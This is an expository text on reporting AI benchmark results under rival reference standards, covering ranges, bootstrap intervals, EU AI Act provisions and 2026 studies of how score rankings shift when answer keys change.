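A table of three systems and two standards is easy to read, but evaluators often condense larger ones, such as a table of 30 systems and 20 standards. Here is what readers would learn about P, Q and R from several kinds of report.

| Form of report | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full table | 94 under A, 54 under B | 54 under A, 94 under B | 74 under both |
| Range | 54–94 | 54–94 | 74–74 |
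| Standard deviation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Distribution over standards | half at 54, half at 94 | half at 54, half at 94 | all at 74 |
| Dominance | dominates neither Q nor R | dominates neither P nor R | dominates neither P nor Q |
| Weights on A that put it first | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | none, apart from a three-way tie at 0.5 |

The range distinguishes R from the other two, but P and Q have the same range because it doesn't show which standard gave which score. It also omits every score except the lowest and highest. A system that scores 54 under one standard and 94 under nine has the same range as one that scores 94 under one standard and 54 under nine. Naming the standard at each end, as in "54 (B) to 94 (A)", fixes the first problem and takes up almost no space.

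The standard deviation uses every score, including the ones in the middle. But it doesn't show which standard gave the higher score, and without the mean it doesn't show how well a system scored. A system that scores 20 under both standards has a standard deviation of 0, the same as R. Adding a duplicate standard can also change the result. If the evaluator adds A′, the exact copy of A, P's standard deviation falls from 20 to 18.9, while its range stays the same. Evaluators should state their formula, since dividing by K − 1 instead of K turns P's 20 into 28.3. Anyone who writes "74 ± 20" should explain that the 20 measures disagreement between standards, because most readers will take it for a margin of error.

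A distribution is most useful when there are many standards, for example when each of 200 annotators supplies one. The evaluator can draw a histogram of the system's 200 scores or report that it scores above 80 under three-quarters of them. If each standard is weighted by its number of users, the distribution shows what share of users get each level of accuracy. For example, if 70% of users are under A, P is 94% accurate for them and 54% accurate for the other 30%. The distribution doesn't show who is in each group. Two systems can have identical histograms even if each does well for the annotators the other fails.

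Dominance doesn't separate P, Q and R, but it becomes useful with more systems. The earlier examples also included T, which scored 90 under A and 66 under B, U (72 and 68) and V (54 and 70). R dominates U and V, so no user has a reason to choose either of them on accuracy if R is available. That leaves a shortlist of P, Q, R and T, which the evaluator reached without choosing any weights. However, dominance doesn't reflect the size of a lead. If one system leads another by a single point under one of 20 standards, the other doesn't dominate it, even with a 30-point lead under each of the remaining 19.

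Reporting the weights at which each system comes first adds the most detail. For two systems this means giving the break-even weight, but the same calculation works for the whole shortlist. Q comes first if A's weight is below 0.44, T if it is between 0.44 and 0.75, and P if it is above 0.75. R never comes first, although no other system dominates it and it has the best worst-case score of the four. A reader who cares most about the worst-served users would overlook R if the evaluator published only the winning weights. Those weights also don't indicate the size of the lead. Summarising them as shares of all possible weights (Q 44%, T 31%, P 25%) would treat every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is the sort of assumption that publishing the separate scores was supposed to avoid.

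Even the full table doesn't show which questions a system got wrong, so a hospital can't tell whether the errors under its own standard concern minor details or dosages.

### How chance widens a range

A serious objection to publishing ranges is that they are too wide. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% under each of four standards, and the evaluator uses a separate set of 100 questions for each. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest score will, on average, be about 8 points above the lowest by chance alone.

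The expected gap grows with the number of standards and shrinks as the tests get longer. These figures are also for a true accuracy of 80% and use the normal approximation.

| Standards | 100 questions each | 400 questions each | 1,600 questions each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

A 12-point range in scores is therefore strong evidence of a real difference if it comes from two standards and tests of 400 questions, but it is no evidence of one if it comes from ten standards and tests of 100 questions.

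These figures assume separate questions for each standard. More often, rival standards mark the same answers, so their scores aren't independent. Answers that both standards mark the same way don't affect the gap between the scores, and an evaluator who ignores this overlap will usually get the gap's margin of error wrong.

The remedy is a paired version of the bootstrap, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the most common way in machine learning to estimate uncertainty from the test data. From a test of 100 questions, the evaluator draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps its marks under every standard, which makes the method paired. The evaluator calculates the difference between the scores under A and B on this new set, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a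 95% interval.

For systems that always match A or B on contested items, a formula gives nearly the same result. The standard error of the difference on n questions is

√[(d − d²(2p − 1)²) ÷ n]

For P, this is 4.9 points, so its gap of 40 has an interval of about 30 to 50. For R, it is 6.3 points. R's gap is zero, but the interval runs from about −12 to 12, so R could favour one of the standards by ten points in a larger set of similar questions. Pairing makes little difference here, because so many items are contested. It matters much more on a test of 400 questions with 5% contested. A system with scores near 80 that splits the contested items evenly has a standard error of 1.1 points when the evaluator pairs the marks, and an evaluator who treats the scores as independent would put it at 2.8. (That test has only 20 contested items, so even the paired interval is rough.)

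The evaluator should bootstrap the difference between scores under two named standards, not the range. R's range is zero, and because a range can't be negative, random variation can only increase it. Across the resampled tests, it would average about 5 points. Testing every pair of standards risks finding differences by chance. Ten standards form 45 pairs, and even if a system were equally accurate under all ten, about two of the 45 intervals would be expected to exclude zero.

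The bootstrap estimates only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. It doesn't account for mistakes in the standards or for a model that gives different answers when asked again. If several questions concern the same patient, the evaluator should resample them as a group, since they aren't independent.

### Selective quotation

A long table gives a company more numbers to choose from. The developer of P can advertise "94% accuracy" and leave out its score under standard B. The more standards there are, the more chance inflates the best score. If a system has a true accuracy of 80% under each of ten standards, measured on separate sets of 100 questions, its best score will be about 86% on average.

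Reporting just the mean prevents selective quotation only if the company can't see the separate scores, and a company that tests its own product always can. Publishing the table at least lets a competitor or journalist point out the score of 54. Evaluators can make selective quotation harder by always printing the name of the standard next to a score and by putting the lowest score beside the highest in any summary.

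*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning in a proposed standard for reporting whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to publish results under different test conditions, such as with and without safeguards, or to state that they didn't test any. It argues that routinely reporting such results may help to combat cherry-picking. Its example table has a row for each condition, with a mean score, a 95% interval and the highest score. An evaluator could use the same layout with a row for each reference standard.

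Another worry is that people won't read a long table. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found some support for this when they interviewed evaluators, engineers and people in policy. All the policy interviewees wanted clear takeaways, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. Evaluation Cards, an online system that collects published AI test results, therefore has a plain-language summary view and a research view with settings and metrics, both drawn from the same records.

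Reporting the score under every standard also links each headline figure to the results behind it. Published results often give only a model, a benchmark and a score. Ghosh and colleagues instead record a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that combines several of them, the individual benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, can be traced to a result that Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced questions in a 500-question version. The path has no level for the reference standard, but an evaluator could probably enter "accuracy under A" and "accuracy under B" as separate metrics. Without such labels, the two scores would appear to be conflicting measurements of the same thing.

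A long table can also leave few questions behind each score if it splits the results by subgroup. Dividing 1,200 questions evenly by four patient groups and three languages leaves 100 in each cell, with a standard error of about 4 points. Adding standards doesn't have this effect because the same answers are graded against each one, so the score under each of five standards is still based on all 1,200 questions.

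### Readers who must still choose

A hospital group choosing a system, or a regulator deciding whether to approve one, must turn the table of scores into a decision. The case for separate scores is that the buyer or regulator knows more about that decision than the evaluator did. A hospital group that gets 60% of its questions from clinics under standard A can give A a weight of 0.6. T then scores 80.4, P 78, R 74 and Q 70, so the group should choose T. A group that gets 90% of its questions from clinics under A should choose P, which scores 90 to T's 87.6. Each group can state and justify its own weights, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess its circumstances in advance.

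A regulator may prefer to set a minimum score under each standard. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, reporting metrics separately still leaves a choice between priorities, which the regulator makes when it sets the thresholds. If it requires at least 70 under both standards, only R passes. If it requires 65, T and U pass as well. If it requires 80 under A and 60 under B, only T passes. By contrast, if it requires at least 70 on the equal-weight mean, every system except V passes, including P, which answers 46% of questions incorrectly under B.

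It isn't obvious how high the minimum should be. One option is to compare the system with people who do the same job, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether to compare it with an average person or the best one, and whether it has to do better on one metric or on all of them. Their answer depends on what the system will do. A melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only assists general practitioners could be less accurate. When there are rival standards, a doctor also has a separate score under each one. A doctor who follows B throughout and gets 57 shared items right would score 97 under B and 57 under A. R scores higher than that doctor under A but 23 points lower under B, and only the result under B matters to a clinic that uses B.

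Requiring a minimum score under every standard also makes a system more likely to fail by bad luck. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 74% under each of four standards, and the regulator tests it on 100 separate questions for each. It has about an 85% chance of reaching a 70% minimum on any one test, but only about a 50% chance of doing so on all four. A regulator can reduce this risk by using longer tests, or by applying the requirement to the interval for each score instead of the score itself.

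### What reporting standards ask for

Burnell and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* that aggregate metrics make it hard to see where a system fails. They called for evaluators to break results down by relevant features of the problems and to release the results for each item. They were concerned with different kinds of questions, but item-by-item results would also help with rival standards. If evaluators publish a system's answers, anyone can mark them against a standard that the original test left out. Publishing only whether each answer was right or wrong is less useful, because a reader who knows that an answer to a four-option multiple-choice question was wrong under standard A can't tell whether it would have been right under standard B.

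STREAM covers more of how evaluators decide what counts as correct. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, set a minimum and a "full credit" level for most of their criteria. At a minimum, a report must describe how its authors made the answer key or grading rubric. For full credit, it must also describe any quality checks and, where relevant, what happened to questions with ambiguous answers. If people graded the answers, the report should give their level of agreement and explain how they settled disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, while leaving the decision to one senior person gives that person too much influence.

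Several of their examples handle disagreement by removing the disputed items. In one, two experts check the answer key, and the evaluators drop five questions on which the experts disagree. In another, the evaluators exclude the 7% of responses on which graders can't agree after discussion. This is reasonable if the questions were badly written, but it also removes every question on which experts have good reasons to differ. Deleting the 40 contested items from the invented test would leave P, Q and R with the same score of 54 out of 60, or 90%. That is higher than their mean of 74, and it still doesn't show which standard each one follows. Readers need to know how many questions the evaluators removed and why.

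STREAM also asks developers to justify their summary statistic and to include a measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs. For dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the highest score as well as the mean, because a single dangerous answer could do great harm. They don't ask for a score under each rival answer key. Their standard covers only how developers report a test, so a developer could meet it in full with a poor test.

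Reporting falls well short of these requirements. Ghosh and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. After grouping results for the same model, benchmark and metric, they found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with another organisation's.

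Evaluation Cards found that scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric. This check ignores sampling error, so it will produce false alarms on short tests. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, two independent scores on 100-question tests will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Still, the finding suggests that a score often depends on undocumented choices. An evaluator who adds a column for every reference standard should document those choices too, or readers may think the standards caused a difference that came from the choices.

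### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some reporting of accuracy for high-risk systems, which include those for certain uses in education and law enforcement and those in products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such a system must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

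Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy in the Act means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, not the share of correct answers. The provider therefore has to choose suitable metrics, decide how to balance them, measure them on representative data and set an acceptable level. The Act prescribes none of these choices. They argue that combining several metrics into one makes it harder for an outside auditor to identify the provider's value judgments, which weakens the duty to document them.

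The Act does require one kind of breakdown. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, providers' technical documentation must give the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend the system to be used. It must also explain why the metrics are appropriate. But the instructions for customers need to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 13* page.

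None of these provisions mentions separate scores for rival reference standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the reasoning behind the breakdown by group may also apply to separate metrics, and one could extend it to standards. If a company sold a diagnostic system to hospitals that follow different guidelines, each hospital's patients would arguably be a specific group, and the company would have to document the system's accuracy for each group. No court has decided this, and a company could reply that the Act covers only groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity.

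There is still time to settle the question because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. In an analysis published in April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected authorities to be able to fine companies over these rules from August 2027. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would probably include a melanoma detector.

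Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness was still in preparation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set out procedures for choosing and documenting metrics but leave the choices to providers.

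## Whether changing the reference standard changes scores and rankings

The most direct way to test how much a reference standard matters is to mark the same answers again with a different answer key, so that any change in the score comes from the key alone. Researchers ran several such tests in 2026. Most used keys whose makers were trying to record the same truth, which is a milder change than swapping the American definition of hypertension for the European one. Even so, scores changed in almost every case. Rankings changed less, and mainly among systems with similar scores.

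### Marking the same labels twice

*Same Output, Different Gold* uses a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service messages in six languages. Two annotators independently labelled nearly every message, and the benchmark's makers combined their labels into the released answer key. Experts also labelled about a tenth of the messages from scratch, which left 2,628 messages with two defensible keys. The researchers treated the two annotators as if they were systems and scored each one's labels against both keys.

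They scored the labels with F1, the measure from the melanoma example, which for this task works out as

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (items the annotator marked + items in the key)

If an annotator marks 10 items and 9 of them match the 10 in the key, F1 is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. Two items match only if they have the same start, end and type. An annotator who includes the country code in a phone number gets no credit for it if the key leaves the code out, and this one disagreement counts as both a wrong item and a missed one. Most disagreements in this benchmark were about where an item starts or ends. When the annotators marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time.

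| Labels marked | Shipped key | Expert key | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| Second annotator | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| First annotator's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

The first annotator's lead disappeared under the expert key. In Hindi, a lead of 3.97 points became a deficit of 1.30. This change of 5.27 points is too large to be chance, so the Hindi lead depended on the key. But the deficit itself is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the second annotator is better by the experts' standard.

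The cause was an undocumented software default. When the annotators disagreed and nobody made a third pass to settle it, the software kept the first annotator's labels in 98.7% of cases. The shipped key was therefore partly a copy of the first annotator's answers. An AI system that happened to share that annotator's habits, such as including country codes, would also have gained.

The researchers tried to remove the effect by looking only at messages where the shipped key copied neither annotator. The change in the lead fell to 0.10 points, but with only 135 messages left, the interval ran from −2.81 to 2.94, so they can't tell whether the keys would still match different annotators more closely without the copying. In Swedish, changing the key moved the first annotator's score by only 0.78 points, possibly because the experts' labels, like the shipped key, happened to match the first annotator's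 labels more often than the second's.

The paper recommends that benchmarks publish a "reference-sensitivity band", which shows how far a score can move when only the key changes. The band is the upper end of the 95% interval for the largest change in either annotator's overall score. Here it is 6.3 points, or 3.4 if calculated from the second annotator, whose labels the software copied less often. Under the shipped key, the two annotators' scores differed by less than 6.3 points overall and in each language.

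The band is useful as a caution about single scores, but it is a poor way to judge whether rankings change. If a new key lowered every system's score by 6 points, the band would be wide but the order would stay the same. To compare systems, an evaluator needs the change in the gap between them, which was 2.95 points here. The study also doesn't show how large either figure would be for AI systems, because both sets of labels came from people who worked for the same vendor under the same guidelines.

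### Opposite winners and an unchanged ranking

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ran a similar test on AI models' answers. MultiPref, a public dataset, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. For each comparison, two crowdworkers and two screened experts said which answer was better. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so an expert "majority" often depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Jha avoided this by focusing on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers.

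Experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons, counting ties as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Disagreement is probably more common across the whole dataset, since comparisons on which each group is unanimous tend to be easy. Yet the six models ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels. Six models from another dataset, MT-Bench, also ranked in the same order whether the benchmark's authors or recruited experts supplied the labels, although the two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

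The rankings survived because most of the reversals cancelled out. Disagreement changes a ranking only to the extent that it favours particular models. Suppose two models are compared 1,000 times, and the experts and the crowd pick opposite winners in 92 of those comparisons. If the experts prefer the first model in 50 of the 92 and the second in 42, the first model's win rate differs between the groups by only 0.8 percentage points. If the experts preferred the first model in all 92, it would differ by 9.2 points.

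In MultiPref, replacing experts with crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Jha used this standard deviation to estimate how likely models are to swap places in larger rankings. If each model's win rate shifts independently, the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Assuming a normal distribution, two models 0.8 points apart then have a 38% chance of swapping places, and two models 4.3 points apart have a 5% chance.

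Jha then imagined more models spread evenly over the same 20-point range of win rates. With ten models, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points, and each of the nine neighbouring pairs has about a 20% chance of swapping. The probability that at least one model changes place is then 0.86, compared with 0.28 for six models and 0.9997 for twenty.

These estimates assume the shifts are independent, which may be wrong. Models from one company often write in a similar style, so annotators who like that style would move them all up together. Jha offers one check on the estimates, but its close match with the formula looks like a coincidence. Resampling the real comparisons displaced a model 28% of the time, as the formula predicts for six models with even gaps of 4 points. The real gaps were uneven, with one of 11.1 points and four between 0.8 and 2.9, and for those the formula gives about 0.6.

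One model changing place is also a small change to the ranking. In the ten-model case, the same assumptions imply that only about 2 of the 45 pairs would reverse. This matters to readers who want to know which model is first, but not to those who want to know roughly which models are good.

The same labels also affect tests of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Jha compared three judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of each group. All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Gemma-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B did (43.2% to 42.7%), but less often with the crowd (46.9% to 47.9%). Gaps this small could easily be chance, and the two judges were not scored on the same comparisons. Still, a developer who chose the judge with the higher figure would choose Gemma-4 based on the expert labels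 and Qwen3.6-27B based on the crowd labels.

### Which leads can reverse

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) give a condition under which a reversal is impossible in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*. If changing the key moves one system's score by m₁ points and another's by m₂, the gap between them changes by at most m₁ + m₂, so a lead larger than that sum cannot be reversed. In the personal-data benchmark, the sum was 4.95 + 2.00 = 6.95 points and the lead was 2.83, so a reversal was possible.

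Changing the reference standard can move each system's accuracy by at most the share of contested items, so the gap between two systems can change by at most twice that share. If 5% of items are contested, a lead of more than 10 points cannot be reversed, whatever the systems answered. With 40% contested, as in the invented test, this guarantee is useless because it covers only leads above 80 points.

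Much smaller leads usually survive in practice, because changing the reference standard tends to move all the scores in the same direction. Lu and colleagues rescored five search systems after replacing graded relevance labels with a plain yes or no. Every system's score on a standard measure of the top ten results rose by 13.7 to 15.8 points, so no gap changed by more than 2.1 points, and the order stayed the same. Stricter tests for code lowered pass rates, in one case from 79.4% to 65.6%, but left three coding models in the same order.

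Some rankings do reverse in larger groups of systems. TACRED tests whether a program can identify the relation between two names in a sentence, such as a person and an employer. After other researchers relabelled it under the same guidelines, Lu and colleagues scored the saved answers of 45 systems against both versions. The order changed in 88 of the 990 pairs of systems. In 40 of those pairs, the systems were within half a point of each other, and for all 88, the bootstrap interval for the difference included zero.

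They also examined translation, where automatic scorers compare a system's output with a human translation. Two translators can correctly word the same sentence in different ways. With 21 systems and five sets of human translations, changing the set reversed the order of 12 to 24 of the 210 pairs of systems, depending on the scorer.

An AI judge can also serve as the reference standard. *Omni2Web* (2026), a test of building websites from audio and video, rescored the same 300 outputs from six recent models with two judges other than its original, Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's scores differed from Gemini's by 5.16 points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.867, which means that exactly one pair of models swapped places. DeepSeek-v4-pro's scores differed from Gemini's by 2.09 points, and the ranking stayed the same. All three judges ranked the same model first.

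| What changed | Systems | Pairs that changed order | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relation labels | 45 | 88 of 990 (8.9%) | Lu and colleagues |
| Human translations | 21 | 12–24 of 210 (5.7–11.4%) | Lu and colleagues |
| AI judge, to GPT-5.5 | 6 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | *Omni2Web* |
| AI judge, to DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6 | 0 of 15 | *Omni2Web* |
| Experts to crowdworkers | 6 | 0 of 15 | Jha |
| Tests for computer code | 3 | 0 of 3 | Lu and colleagues |

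However, two systems that score close together under one key may not do so under another. In a harder version of the relation task, which uses whole documents, the original key omitted many true relations, so systems lost points for finding them. Lu and colleagues retrained two published systems, DREEAM and ATLOP, and scored their answers with both the original key and a corrected one. DREEAM led by 0.6 points under the original key, effectively a tie, but trailed by 2.2 points under the corrected key, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

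When Lu and colleagues trained both systems on data labelled in the corrected way, DREEAM moved back ahead by about half a point. Systems learn the conventions of the reference standard they train on. A test with fixed answers therefore measures how existing systems perform under a new standard, but gives little evidence about which would lead once developers had adapted.

### Corrected and stricter answer keys

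The largest change in rankings came from correcting a test with many errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied BIRD, which asks AI agents to turn ordinary questions into SQL, the language of database queries. They checked 100 of its questions, corrected 48, and ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions. The agents moved five places on average and up to nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32.

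Only part of this is due to the answer key. Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 questions, changed background information in 17 cases and altered the data in six, then ran the agents again, so the agents' answers changed as well. CHESS gained 26 questions and lost 7. For 12 of the 26 gains, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those CHESS's original answer already matched the corrected reference. With 100 questions, each score also has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so some of the movement is probably chance. But the agents' original ranking on the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full test, so the small sample can't explain all of the movement.

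Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, scored the same answers to another SQL test, Spider-Realistic, against three standards. The first runs the model's query and the reference query on the one database Spider provides for each subject, and counts the answer as correct if the results match. Two different queries can return the same table by coincidence, so the second standard, Spider's official metric, runs both queries on dozens of databases and requires a match on all of them. For the third, two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without seeing the results of either automatic check.

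Their systems decline to answer when unsure. A statistical procedure uses half of the questions to set the confidence threshold so that, on average, no more than 10% of all questions get a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions in the other half that got a wrong answer when the procedure used the single database to set the threshold.

| Standard | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
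| Single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Suite of databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Under the single database, both models seem to stay within the promised 10%. The experts found that both exceed it by a wide margin. The suite is stricter than the single database, but it gives Kwai-32B a higher figure than the experts did and XiYan-32B a lower one. It also makes XiYan-32B look much safer than Kwai-32B, while the experts' labels put Kwai-32B slightly ahead. Kwai-32B's lead, 2.8 points on a test of 508 questions, may well be due to chance. The study was designed to measure how reliable the reported risk is, and it doesn't rank models.

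An AI reviewer then examined every answer that the suite had rejected. It found a real error in only 35% of them and attributed the other rejections to ambiguous questions, faulty reference queries or unrealistic test data. The experts similarly judged about 36–37% of the rejected answers wrong, but they also judged 15–18% of the accepted answers wrong, and the AI reviewer hadn't checked those. Rechecking only the rejected answers can raise a system's accuracy but can't lower it. Counting only the errors that the reviewer confirmed reduces Kwai-32B's error rate from 20.0% to 4.8%, far below the experts' figure of 17.2%.

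Liu and colleagues also used the reviewer's labels to define four nested conventions, each of which counts fewer of the rejected answers as wrong than the one before. They applied these to two versions of the abstention method, one built with the single database and the other with the suite. For Kwai-32B, the suite version had this much lower an error rate:

| Rejected answers that count as wrong | Advantage in points |
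| --- | --- |
| All of them | 10.38 |
| Errors and cases of unrealistic test data | 3.92 |
| Errors only | 2.80 |
| Errors on which both of the reviewer's passes agreed | 2.05 |
| Agreed errors that neither pass called borderline | 1.34 |

The suite version stays ahead under all four conventions, but its advantage shrinks by 87%, from 10.38 points to 1.34. Its answer rate was also 17 points lower, which accounts for nearly all of the advantage. Someone deciding whether the improvement is worth the extra refusals could reasonably say yes at 10.38 points and no at 1.34, so changing the standard can change a decision even when the ranking stays the same. Because each convention is a subset of the one before, agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent standards would be.

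### Conventions that nobody wrote down

The scoring program is also part of the standard. In the test that cut DROP's exact-match score to 33.3%, Nayeem and Rafiei reworded the answers and kept the reference fixed. For exact matching, this has the same effect as rewording the reference, because "colour" fails to match "color" whichever is in the reference. A more generous DROP score, which gives credit for shared words, fell only to 77.2%. Reordered dates kept full credit, since "21 April 2025" contains the same words as "April 21, 2025".

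Rewording hardly changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One of its scorers checks whether an answer resembles a correct reference more than an incorrect one. Rewording lowered the average similarity to the correct references from 97.0 to 69.2, but 97.0% of the answers still counted as correct. A British spelling makes an answer less similar to both the correct and incorrect references, so the comparison gives the same result.

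These figures come from answers the researchers wrote themselves, 12 pairs for DROP and 33 for TruthfulQA. The audit shows that a scorer can mark down an answer for using a valid convention, but not how often real models lose points this way or whether some lose more than others. Rankings would be most at risk if one model wrote American English and another wrote British English. In 11 benchmarks that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, American forms made up 62.4% to 94.4% of the spellings, dates, times and units that they could classify.

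Some annotation conventions change what a label means. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the methods in 24 published papers, usually classifiers trained for the task, with Jev, a general model that chooses among labelled options without task-specific training. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. On 18 of the other 34, the main cause of the shortfall was an annotation convention that the label's name didn't state. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators had applied the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the answer key.

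A language model drafted these explanations and one of the authors checked them, so the count of 18 is a judgement. Šuppa and Kopčan also tested the idea directly by adding sentences that stated the conventions, which raised Jev's scores by 2.5 points on average, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.4. The effect is real but modest, since fully optimised questions raised the scores by 14.4 points. Unstated conventions probably explain part of the shortfall on many test sets, but all of it on few.

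Nobody marked Jev's answers against a key that used the labels literally, so the study can't show that the ranking would change. But a reversal seems most likely in this kind of comparison, because a trained classifier has learned the annotators' convention from examples, while a general model follows the labels' ordinary meaning. The two therefore follow different standards, as P and Q do in the invented test. The systems in the TACRED comparison had mostly learned from the same labels, so they would have had fewer such differences.

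### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies settles the question for rival standards. The comparison of 45 systems covers mostly older ones, and its relabelling followed the same guidelines as the original labels. *Omni2Web* tests recent models, but only six, and its standards are the opinions of other AI models. Jha's two groups of annotators may really have different preferences, but that study also tests only six models. An answer key that corrects another's mistakes agrees with it on most items by design. Two medical guidelines or two schools of law might disagree on many more items, and those disagreements wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

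A decisive study would give several dozen current models the same questions and mark their answers under at least three standards. People who work by each standard would write its answer key without seeing the other keys or any model's answers, which would prevent the kind of copying that distorted the personal-data benchmark. Half of the questions might name the standard and half leave it out, since a model can satisfy every standard only if it is told which one applies. The researchers would publish the share of questions whose correct answer differs between keys and, for each pair of models, how much the gap between their scores changes from one standard to another, with a paired confidence interval.

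Measuring precisely how much a change of standard shifts the gap between two models would take a long test. Suppose two standards disagree on 20% of the questions, the models give different answers to half of those, and every answer matches one standard or the other. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the change in the gap when the standard is switched is about 4 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points takes 4,000 questions.

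Evaluators could choose nearly any weights without misleading anyone about which model is better if almost all the reversals were between models that were tied under both standards. But if some models clearly led under one standard and clearly trailed under another, some users relying on a single ranking would pick the wrong model, whatever the weights.

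## How much systems with the same average differ

On the invented test, P and Q both average 74 but differ by 40 points under each standard. To look for real pairs like them, an evaluator needs a test with a separate score for each standard and several systems whose means are close. Two tests of Islamic law come nearest to this. Their tables contain many near ties, but no tied models differ by school in anything like the way P and Q do. One likely reason is that the questions name the school, so a model can do well under all of them. (Unless the text credits them to someone, the means, ranges and comparisons below are new calculations from the published scores.)

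### One set of questions, four sets of answers

Atif and colleagues call their test FiqhQA, after *fiqh*, the Arabic word for Islamic jurisprudence. It has 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage, with a separate answer for each of the four main Sunni schools. One asks about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe but the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't. Each prompt names one school, so a model answers every question four times in English and four times in Arabic. GPT-4o marks each answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong.

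This table gives the percentage of fully correct answers. The lower end of each range is the model's worst-case score.

| Language and model | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English: GPT-4o | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 45.8 | 37–56 |
| English: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 40.5 | 34–50 |
| English: Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 36.8 | 35–42 |
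| English: Allam | 22 | 27 | 21 | 26 | 24.0 | 21–27 |
| English: Gemma 2 9B | 18 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 23.5 | 18–28 |
| English: Aya Expanse 8B | 11 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 15.3 | 11–21 |
| Arabic: GPT-4o | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28.3 | 26–30 |
| Arabic: Fanar | 23 | 31 | 28 | 29 | 27.8 | 23–31 |
| Arabic: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 25.5 | 17–31 |
| Arabic: Allam | 7 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 9.0 | 7–11 |
| Arabic: Aya Expanse 8B | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 5–10 |
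| Arabic: Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5.8 | 2–8 |

In two pairs of systems, the means are within half a point of each other. In Arabic, GPT-4o and Fanar (a model built for Arabic and English) differ by at most 3 points for any school. In English, Allam and Gemma differ by at most 4 points, or about five answers out of 120.

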